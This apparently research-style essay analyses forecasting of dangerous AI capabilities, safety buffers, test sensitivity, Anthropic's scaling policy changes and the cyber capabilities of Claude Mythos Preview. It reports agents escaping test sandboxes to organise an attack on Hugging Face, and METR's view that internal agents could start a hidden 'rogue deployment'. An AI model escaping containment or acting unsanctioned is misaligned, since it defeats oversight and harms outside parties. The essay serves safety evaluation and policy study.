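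Anthropic's August report shows how hard it was to estimate the acceleration even with the data in hand. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the report at the time as showing signs of acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

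METR, which read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so a reader of the public report could easily have inferred a safety margin that did not exist.

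On the same day in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a broader estimate. Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. The range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

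That range makes a large difference to a target set a year ahead. Suppose a developer expects a dangerous ability in 12 months at the old pace:

| Actual pace, compared with the old one | When the ability arrives | Position of a nine-month safety plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 9.2 months | Finished about a week early |
| 2 times | 6 months | Three months late |
| 3 times | 4 months | Five months late |

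People who follow the subject closely had not expected a doubling. Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team was surprised, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had thought earlier in 2026 that AI was probably not yet helping enough to cause a large acceleration. Outsiders also lacked data on internal models. Mowshowitz says one could argue from public models alone that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, but the internal models made that view untenable.

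Whether the pace will rise again is harder to say. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping. Progress depends on computing power and better methods, so if computing grows as before, doubling the overall pace requires methods to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times (2² to 3²) as productive. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra suggests that labour may now need to be about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

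Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the gains could compound very rapidly. By the same arithmetic, progress could also slow, because AI's contribution must keep growing to hold the new pace. Assuming that progress will stay at twice the old rate is therefore also a forecast, and it isn't clearly a cautious one.

Outsiders cannot check the expectation that triggered Anthropic's decision. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts of how future models would score, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The filing names no future models and gives neither a size nor a date for the expected acceleration. This would matter more if Anthropic were using a private forecast to claim that it had not met a threshold, rather than announcing that it had.

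An early trigger also needs a ready response. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Under its policy, it plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and strengthen security research. It also recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

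### Dangers nobody has named

A forecast must address a question that can later be answered, so a capability nobody has thought of has no forecasting record. An outside reader can sometimes spot what was missed. In May 2026, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Six months later, METR's own assessment described roughly this situation. METR had not predicted when it would happen, but had identified the danger early enough for people to watch for it.

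In other cases, the ability exists before anyone looks for it. Some of Gusev and Bernal Neira's results came from a model that had been public for almost two months. They concluded that models could do this kind of research before the two of them noticed. A forecaster could have predicted that agents would gain this ability at some future date without knowing that they already had it.

Gusev and Bernal Neira also recount an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents escaped their isolated environments onto the internet and turned an online service into an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Computer intrusion was on every developer's list, and many people were forecasting scores on intrusion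 tests. But those scores measure what an agent can do when someone sets it a task, so even a perfect forecast of them would not have included hundreds of agents organising an attack that no human had directed.

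## How much warning does closing a gap require?

Forecasts of dangerous capabilities have been wrong by months or years, so a developer can't safely time its preparations to a predicted date. It can instead start early and leave a buffer between the capability level that triggers action and the level at which harm becomes possible. The buffer's required size depends on how often the developer tests, how long its safeguards take to build, how wrong its tests can be, and how suddenly models can improve.

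The following arithmetic is an illustration, and its round numbers don't come from any developer's policy. The unit is a month of ordinary progress, meaning the improvement that the best models normally make in a month. A model is "6 months short of danger" if getting from its level to the dangerous one would take six months at the usual pace. Using this unit for both waiting time and gains in ability lets us add them together.

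### Adding up the buffer

The sum has four terms:

- *D* is the time between tests.
- *L* is the time it takes to build the safeguards.
- *J* is the size of a sudden jump in ability, on top of ordinary progress.
- *E* is the test error, or how far a model's real ability may exceed its measured ability.

Suppose the developer starts building safeguards once a test puts its best model at or above a trigger level. In the unluckiest case, a test puts the model just below the trigger, so nobody acts, although the model is really *E* months above it. The developer doesn't test again for *D* months, and its models gain another *D* in the meantime. The next test sets off the alarm, but the safeguards take *L* months, during which models gain another *L*. If a jump of *J* also happens along the way, ability is *D* + *L* + *J* + *E* above the trigger by the time the safeguards are ready. The safety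 buffer *B* must be at least that large:

*B* ≥ *D* + *L* + *J* + *E*.

Take tests every three months, safeguards that need six months and a test error of one month. The buffer then depends on the jump:

| Size of jump (*J*) | Sum | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 + 6 + 0 + 1 | 10 months |
| 7 months | 3 + 6 + 7 + 1 | 17 months |
| 13 months | 3 + 6 + 13 + 1 | 23 months |

The two jump sizes are the central figure and upper end of an estimate for one 2026 model, from Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). One model is little evidence of how large jumps usually are, and the next jump could exceed 13 months.

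A developer that expects no jump would choose a buffer of 10 months. If a 7-month jump then comes in month 5, events unfold like this:

| Month | Event | Distance from danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A test puts the model just below the trigger | 9 months short |
| 3 | The next test sets off the alarm, and work on safeguards begins | 6 months short |
| 5, before the jump | Work continues | 4 months short |
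| 5, after the jump | A new model comes into use | 3 months past |
| 9 | The safeguards are ready | 7 months past |

People could misuse the new model for four months. If the jump had come in the first two months, they could have done so for seven, which equals the shortfall in the buffer. The safeguards might also be too weak when they arrive, because the developer designed them for a model on the verge of being dangerous and now has one that is seven months past that point.

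### Why the real figures may be larger

Six months is a short time to build safeguards. In its first safety policy, Anthropic (2023) described stronger protections against misuse and theft, which it was already preparing. Anthropic (2026) reports that it activated them in May 2025, about 20 months after publishing the policy. The company might have moved faster if a model had needed them sooner. Still, with *L* = 20, the buffer is 24 months before any jump, more than the largest figure in the first table.

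For some safeguards, nobody knows *L*. Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights whose highest security standard is meant to stop the world's most capable cyber forces. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. A wider buffer gives a company more time, but that isn't enough if the company can't build the safeguard on its own.

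Assuming only one month of test error is also optimistic. In AISI's tests, limiting models to a small token budget cut the length of the intrusion tasks they could finish by a factor of about seven. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the pace AISI estimated in February.

The sum also assumes that progress keeps its usual pace. If it runs at *v* times that pace, models gain more during every month of waiting, and the condition becomes

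*B* ≥ *v*(*D* + *L*) + *J* + *E*.

METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace was about twice the earlier one. With *v* = 2, the three buffers grow from 10, 17 and 23 months to 19, 26 and 32. A developer could limit this growth by testing more often and building faster, but it would have to halve both *D* and *L* to prevent it entirely.

### The price of a wide buffer

With a 23-month buffer, a developer must begin work on safeguards when its best model is still almost two years short of danger. If there is no jump and the tests are accurate, the developer learns within three months that the model has reached the trigger. The safeguards are ready six months later, at least 14 months before a model needs them.

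A developer can build safeguards before they are needed and leave them switched off, which doesn't affect users and limits the expense to engineering. But a developer that fears sudden jumps in capability can't rely on a last-minute warning to switch them on, so it may have to run them early. Filters then block legitimate questions from biologists and security staff, even though the model could not have helped an attacker much.

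A trigger set far ahead of the danger is also hard to define. Suppose, for example, that the danger begins when a model can finish intrusions that would take a skilled person 40 hours. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a 10-month buffer puts the trigger at tasks of about 9 hours, a 17-month buffer at just over 3 hours, and a 23-month buffer at about 80 minutes. The best models that AISI has tested are already past all three. An 80-minute task may also have little in common with a 40-hour campaign, which requires an intruder to spend days keeping track of many machines and recovering from setbacks.

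Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about precursors also apply to such triggers. They add that a small increase in scale could take a model from having few of the precursors to having all of them. The test for the early trigger would then give no earlier warning than a test for the danger itself.

Whether a wide buffer is justified depends on the harm. Fourteen months of unnecessary filtering is a minor burden compared with a small chance of an epidemic, but a large one compared with a rise in petty fraud. A company that uses the same buffer width for every row of its plan will therefore be too cautious on some rows and leave others exposed.

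### Holding a model back

The calculation so far applies to a developer that puts new models into use while still working on the safeguards. The developer can instead set up a release gate, testing every model before release and holding back any that needs safeguards it doesn't yet have.

When capability jumps in month 5, a developer with a release gate tests the new model, finds that it is 3 months past the danger level, and withholds it until month 9. Customers wait four months, but nobody outside the company can misuse the model in the meantime. A 13-month jump wouldn't allow outside misuse either. The developer doesn't have to predict the jump's size because the test comes afterward, provided that the capability is on its list and the test works.

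*D* drops out of the sum because a planned release prompts the test, whatever the calendar says. *L* turns into waiting time. The buffer still has to cover the test error and the gains *P* that a released model makes from better tools, fine-tuning and cheaper computing before the developer tests it again and reacts:

*B* ≥ *E* + *P*.

If *E* is 1 and *P* is 3, a buffer of 4 months is enough for a jump of any size. But the buffer needed depends on the test. With a small token budget, *E* might be 13, and the buffer would then have to be 16 months. For a model with public weights, *P* covers the model's whole lifetime.

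Starting early still helps under a release gate because it shortens the delay. A developer that does nothing until it finds a dangerous model must hold that model for the full six months. This gives the developer a commercial reason to prepare, but also a reason to hope the test comes back negative, and Karnofsky has described how strong that pressure can be.

Developers sometimes hold models back. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes how Anthropic kept that model from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction was partial, since selected organisations had access from April. In June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards.

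A release gate does nothing about dangers that exist before release. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic called these containment risks, meaning risks from merely possessing a powerful model. Thieves might steal the weights and use them to make weapons, or the model might escape while staff were using it. The company therefore planned two gates. It would put security measures in place before training a dangerous model, and protections against misuse before anyone, including its own staff, used one.

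Internal use of AI models is already a concern. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded that agents working inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without human knowledge. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were also in internal tests, so a check at release could not have stopped them.

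For risks from theft and internal use, a developer can pause training when the alarm goes off. Its models then stop improving while it builds the safeguards, so *L* drops out of the sum. *D* and *J* remain because a jump between two tests creates a model worth stealing before anyone knows what it can do.

| Arrangement | What the buffer must cover | Buffer for a 7-month jump |
|---|---|---|
| New models go into use while the developer builds safeguards | *D* + *L* + *J* + *E* | 17 months |
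| Training pauses until the safeguards are ready | *D* + *J* + *E* | 11 months |
| Release waits for the safeguards, and the danger comes only from release | *E* + *P* | 4 months |

### Dangers that no test covers

All three arrangements depend on some test eventually triggering a response. An unlisted capability has no such test, so the developer has no trigger to move earlier. A release gate would let the model through because it had passed every listed test. Some safeguards may help by accident, since security against theft protects every capability a model has, but nobody can plan on that.

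Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of testing that places dangers on a single scale *y*, from mild to severe. The AI model's true level at time *t* is *y*ₜ. Tests for levels above *y*ₜ always come back negative, because the AI model can't do what they require. Tests for levels below *y*ₜ may detect the ability or miss it.

How well the tests cover each part of the scale is the test sensitivity *r*(*y*). In a narrow slice of the scale with width d*u*, the chance that the tests there detect the model's ability is *r*(*u*)d*u*. The result of the whole evaluation is the highest danger level that any test detects,

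*ŷ* = sup(*y* : *M*(*y*) = 1),

where *M*(*y*) = 1 means that a test found the ability at level *y*, and "sup" picks out the highest such level.

For the result to be no higher than some level *y*, the tests must have missed the ability in every slice between *y* and *y*ₜ. Multiplying the chances of all those misses together gives

*P*(*ŷ* ≤ *y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*),

with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ. The chance of noticing that a model has crossed a threshold is one minus this quantity, with the threshold in place of *y*. If *r* is constant and the model is *x* units past the threshold, that chance is

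1 − exp(−*rx*).

With *r* = 0.5 and a model 2 units past the threshold, *rx* is 1 and the chance of detection is 1 − exp(−1), or 63%. It would be 39% at 1 unit past and 95% at 6 units. In general, a developer that wants a 95% chance of detection must allow for the model getting about 3/*r* units past the threshold before the alarm goes off:

| Test sensitivity (*r*) | Distance past the threshold for 95% detection |
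|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 units |
| 0.5 | 6 units |
| 0.1 | 30 units |
| 0 | No distance is enough |

Where no test exists, *r* is zero, so the exponent and the chance of detection are also zero. Suppose the tests cover nothing in the first 2 units past the threshold and have a sensitivity of 0.5 after that. The chance of catching a model is then zero at 2 units past the threshold and reaches 63% at 4 units. If no test covers a capability at any level, the chance stays at zero however dangerous the model becomes.

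More frequent testing doesn't help in this model. Bova and colleagues assume that a test gives the same result until something changes, so repeating an old test of an old ability adds no information. Only newly written tests, or tests that the AI system has just become able to pass, can raise the estimate.

### Late alarms and low estimates

Bova and colleagues ran simulations with danger on a scale from 0 to 10, the threshold at 5, and models gaining one unit of danger per time step. They looked at two kinds of failure, bias and lag. Bias is the average gap between estimated and true danger, and lag is the delay before anyone notices that a model has crossed the threshold.

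They compared a sensitive set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive. Counting only the crossings they detected, the sensitive tests took 0.5 steps on average and the weaker ones took 1.5. The weaker tests missed the crossing just under 10% of the time. These results match sensitivities (*r*) of 2 and 0.5 in the formula. The bias soon settles at 1/*r*, so the sensitive tests underestimate the danger by about half a unit and the weaker ones by about 2 units.

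When sensitivity fell to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators had no money to write harder tests, the rate of missed crossings rose to about 10% for the sensitive set and about 40% for the weaker set. When the threshold was moved up to a level the tests barely covered, both sets missed the crossing more than 80% of the time. A developer that raises its threshold without writing harder tests could therefore lose most of its chance of noticing when a model crosses it.

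Putting all the good tests at the dangerous end also made the estimate lag far behind while models were improving towards the threshold, and the alarm came about one step later than with even coverage. Decision-makers would have seen no upward trend and might have cut spending on tests just before they needed them.

Bova and colleagues also simulated a market in which competition quickly drives down spending on new tests. Early investment keeps the estimates accurate at first, and the bias shrinks. Models then outgrow the tests, and a large bias appears just past the threshold. The early accuracy makes this worse because it could persuade people that they understand the danger. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the level of current models and tests for more severe dangers.

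The numbers in these simulations are illustrative, and nobody has measured *r* for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues looked at evaluations by the testing organisations METR and Apollo Research and concluded that they could not yet infer sensitivities from the published results. Their model also puts every danger on one scale and allows no false alarms, although real evaluators must deal with false alarms and with combinations of abilities. They note that staff under deadline pressure may dismiss a true alarm as false, and then a short lag doesn't help. The result for untested dangers doesn't depend on any of these numbers.

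### Buffers in effective compute

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a real example of the buffer calculation. The company measured its buffer in effective compute, which is roughly the computing needed to train an equally capable model without any improvement in methods. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ operations, and better methods make each operation as effective as three were before, the model's effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ operations.

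Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for the tests to raise an alarm while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger level. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm would be tested again by the time its effective compute had quadrupled, which would put it at two thirds of the dangerous amount. The remaining margin was meant to let training continue while the tests ran.

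These multiples can be turned into months with an example in the company's current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In that example, effective compute grows ninefold in a year, with a factor of three from more computing and another three from better algorithms. A fourfold increase then takes

12 × ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 7.6 months,

and a sixfold increase takes about 9.8 months. A training run covers that distance much faster than the field as a whole does, but the unit still shows how much ability the model gains.

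According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the later versions, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The buffer therefore did not have to cover *L*, only *D* + *J* + *E*. With *D* at 7.6 months, a sixfold buffer left 2.2 months for jumps (*J*) and test error (*E*), which is enough if progress is smooth. A 7-month jump and one month of error would have required 15.6 months, or about a 17-fold buffer.

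Anthropic knew that a model might overshoot the dangerous level during training. If one did, the company would immediately lock down access to the weights, and senior staff would meet to decide whether to delete them. The company also allowed for later improvement by treating a model as dangerous if post-training at less than 1% of the total training cost could make it so.

Effective compute has a weakness as a unit for this purpose, because Anthropic planned to track it with general measures such as loss, which can fall smoothly while a particular ability appears suddenly. For a sixfold buffer to work, a model with a sixth of the dangerous model's effective compute would also have had to show a usable sign of danger. A year later, Snell and colleagues published a fine-tuning method that could forecast harmless abilities only from models with at least a quarter of the compute.

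### What Anthropic changed

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance, and its record of policy changes includes the findings from October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). In one area of risk, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It wrote that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions", so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.

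Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale at the time. It added that numerical predictions might become necessary later. This is a reasonable defence of what it did with the 2024 models, but the company was also saying that it did not know how to measure a buffer, which matters most when progress stops being smooth.

The review also found that one round of tests had finished three days late. Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. This adds three months to *D* in the buffer sum. The total would still fall if the extra time reduced *E* by more than three months. That is possible given how much elicitation can matter, but Anthropic published no figures that would show whether it happens.

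Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) replaced the sixfold buffer with informal forecasts of how much a model's results might improve before the next full round of tests. A fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of improvements after pre-training, would prompt that round. The company counted the improvements in months because it had no good way to measure their effect. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold.

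The same version made *L* more flexible by letting Anthropic use faster interim measures if the full safeguards were not ready, as long as they gave the same level of assurance. It might block certain answers, send dangerous topics to a weaker model or move the weights to an isolated network. If an interim measure takes one month instead of six, the buffer can be five months narrower. If no interim measure was good enough, the company would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights, depending on the risk.

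Under version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as they were up to 30 days earlier. It also publishes an analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis. This version has no numerical buffer and no fixed interval in effective compute.

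Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall behind. It commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have better protections. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. Karnofsky points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, so the old promise was less binding than many people thought.

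Without a firm pause, *L* has to be added back into the sum for theft and internal use, because models may keep improving while the company works on its security. The 30-day rule doesn't replace the pause, because it sets a deadline for telling the public about a dangerous internal model, and the 30 days start only once the company has recognised the danger.

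## What happened when real plans met new capabilities?

Anthropic has twice avoided publicly releasing a model without safeguards against a dangerous new capability, but it followed a plan only the first time. It listed biological weapons as a danger early, designed safeguards against them and switched those safeguards on in May 2025. Less than a year later, one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, became much better at breaking into computers. The company's safety policy had no threshold for that ability, but Anthropic still kept the model from general release.

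### Safeguards designed in advance

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Its policy required the third level, ASL-3, for any model that could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training in obtaining, producing or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a design for the ASL-3 safeguards. It had four layers of protection against misuse:

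1. Access controls would adjust the safeguards to the user, so that a vetted partner could get answers that the public could not.
2. Classifiers, which are models trained to label text, would check requests and answers in real time.
3. Slower monitoring would look at the same conversations again, with a cheap model scanning for anything suspicious and a stronger one examining what it found.
4. Staff would look for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, and retrain the classifiers to resist them.

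Other measures were meant to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Staff would need approval from colleagues to access the weights, company computers would run only approved software, and fake weights would serve as bait for intruders.

These plans were not binding, but Anthropic carried out much of the design. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the ASL-3 protections as classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, security controls and a continuing search for jailbreaks, including a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find them.

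After an earlier launch, Anthropic decided to put the stronger protections on its next and most advanced model without waiting for a test to show that the model had crossed the threshold. It wanted the protections in place before they were required, and it expected them to need several rounds of refinement. When it activated them in May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low.

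The safeguards were therefore in place when the model came out, seven months after the published design.

Anthropic had its safeguards ready because it started work on them before anyone knew when a model would need them. Accurate forecasting contributed little, since most experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey were wrong by years about when a model would match top virologists.

### What the policy changed inside the company

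Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would be easier to jailbreak on these topics without something like the policy. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, the filters at the centre of the design, largely because the policy called for that kind of protection.

He attributes even more of the effect to coordination. Engineers had to run the filters inside the live product at a tolerable cost. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners who sell access to Claude applied the same rules. Many of these people had other priorities, and a public goal with a senior officer responsible for it made this work harder for them to ignore.

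Karnofsky is less sure that the result was worth the effort. He thinks the security record is mixed. The company put a lot of work into limiting how fast data can leave its network, which makes a very large file, such as a model's weights, slow to steal. He worries that this drew attention away from routine security improvements that would help against many kinds of attack.

Staff also disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it should stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard, calling the revision minor. The narrower standard may well have been the sensible one, but on this point Anthropic closed the gap partly by lowering the target. It announced that it had met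 the standard the same month.

Karnofsky has a stake in how the policy looks, but he volunteers its failures, and the jobs he lists are ones a company could easily leave undone without a deadline or a public promise.

### Whether the danger was real

Nobody has established that the models of May 2025 were dangerous enough to need these safeguards. Hong's trial found no clear advantage for novices using AI in a laboratory, but could not rule out a substantial one. Tests of Mythos Preview a year after the activation also gave mixed results.

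Anthropic asked people with biology PhDs to work with the model on a complete plan for a catastrophic scenario. No participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model when it worked as an agent. Specialists could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios. However, the model was the first to nearly match leading experts on a biological sequence design task, and expert testers thought it could save even specialists substantial time.

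The absence of an attack says almost nothing about whether the safeguards were needed. Even at 1.5% a year, the higher of the two risks that the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave, the chance of seeing no major human-caused epidemic in the year and a half since the activation is

(1 − 0.015)^1.5 ≈ 98%.

At the lower figure, it is 99.5%. The outcomes so far would probably look the same whether the safeguards were essential or pointless.

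Even with the danger listed, it was also unclear exactly where the threshold lay. A second threshold in version 3.0 covered models that could "significantly help" well-supported teams make novel weapons with effects far worse than COVID-19's. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help because they made scientists more productive in general. It judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold in the sense it intended, and said it would probably change the wording.

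Anthropic rewrote the threshold on 26 May. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps the new wording, which concerns a model that could replace one of the world's leading specialists, a group of perhaps a few hundred people. This is a clearer target, and the old wording would have covered almost any useful research tool. But Anthropic rewrote it after a model had arguably crossed the old threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the change was a clarification or a retreat.

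Work on the listed danger has continued. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It was only moderately confident of doing so by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run over the previous months. Gap analysis works well for a task like this, which has a named weakness, a measurable target, a date and a team to do the work.

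### A capability with no threshold

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Its four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not computer intrusion. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations as a capability under "active assessment", though never as a formal category. GovAI noticed that the new version dropped these references without explanation, and guessed that Anthropic had come to think cyber operations were unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

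On the same day, Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Version 3.0 takes effect, and an early Mythos Preview enters internal use |
| 2 April | Version 3.1 makes clearer that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners |
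| June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards |
| 8 July | Version 3.4 takes effect, still without a cyber threshold |

The model's most striking improvement was in writing exploits, which are programs or inputs that turn a software flaw into unauthorised access or control. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous leading model, had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, not different flaws.

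Other tests had similar results. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported scores on ExploitGym, a benchmark that gives a model two hours with each of 898 known flaws in widely used software. AISI tested Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated attack on a company network.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
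| Successes on ExploitGym | 15 | 157 |
| Fully patched open-source targets on which the model took complete control | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated attack | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Full completions of the simulated attack | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

AISI also found that Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level intrusion tasks in its tests. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. The simulated network AISI used was easier to attack than many real ones because it had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

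Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute them to general improvements in programming, reasoning and the ability to work alone, which also made the model better at repairing software. A developer that planned only for the skills it meant to teach would therefore have missed the most important capability.

### How sudden the leap was

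The Firefox figures make the change look enormous, but they use the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues warned about. The simulated attack gives a more graded measure, with the average number of steps completed rising from 16 to 22 while the rate of full completion rose from zero to 30%.

Ten attempts are also too few to support the second comparison on their own. By the formula for repeated failures, a model that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, so Opus 4.6 might not have been far behind on that test. Chance cannot explain the Firefox result or the tenfold difference on ExploitGym this way.

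Epoch AI made the broadest estimate. It combined about 15 intrusion benchmarks, most of which test exploits, into a single index. It then fitted a straight line to the leading models' scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

A seven-month lead is large enough to defeat a plan with only a few months to spare, but it is a much smaller surprise than the ninetyfold change in the Firefox counts. The trend would have reached the model's level before the end of the year. Anyone who had extended the trend in February could have predicted the ability and missed only the date, so the event looks more like a foreseeable ability arriving early than an unforeseeable danger.

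Part of the leap came late in the model's development. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that partners received in April. Some people saw nothing special about Mythos because they were relying on outdated test results from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5.

Cheng and colleagues' results on another benchmark, ExploitBench, suggest that a graded test could have given some warning. ExploitBench divides writing an exploit into 16 separately scored capabilities and covers 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside Chrome and other browsers. All the models could trigger the flaws, and Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to get any further. Mythos Preview wrote a complete exploit for 21 of the 41 flaws, while no other model did so for any of them under the same conditions.

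The previous model had already begun to climb ExploitBench's ladder, but the benchmark came out only after Mythos Preview. Before then, no public benchmark for exploits was hard enough to measure what the new model could do. Mythos Preview solved every Cybench problem Anthropic gave it on every try, so Anthropic concluded that the test was no longer very informative about the leading models.

Cheng and colleagues also track how much simulated money Claude models can steal by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move digital currency. Before Claude Opus 4.5, the total had doubled about every 1.1 months. The latest version of the test has only 12 contracts, and a few large thefts can dominate the total, so the rate is a poor guide to intrusion in general. Still, a company with these data had reason to expect big changes within a few months.

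While Mythos Preview was in training, early results suggested to Anthropic that it would have very strong general abilities. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before allowing widespread use by staff, because it wanted assurance that the model would not damage internal systems. Anthropic did not learn from either the early results or the review how good the model would be at writing exploits.

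People outside Anthropic had even less warning. In March, the company's researchers had written that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". That was true of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic was already using a stronger model internally, so anyone who took the statement as a guide to the state of the art was out of date.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

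An attacker has to find a flaw before exploiting it, and the evidence of a leap in finding flaws is weaker than the evidence for exploiting them. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws that still left room for higher scores, so it looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations recorded. In April the count was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above.

That increase coincides with Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview for defence, with up to $100 million in usage credits. With that much extra searching, earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. Carlini and colleagues' best-known example was a flaw that had survived 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It turned up in a series of about a thousand runs that cost just under $20,000. A thousand runs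 with an older model would have made a useful comparison.

Two of the sceptics had evidence. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small models with public weights could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw in code that someone has already picked out is easier than finding it in a whole program, so this doesn't fully answer the claim. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited data-transfer software, had already used several AI tools on it before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead developer saw "no evidence" that it was notably better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

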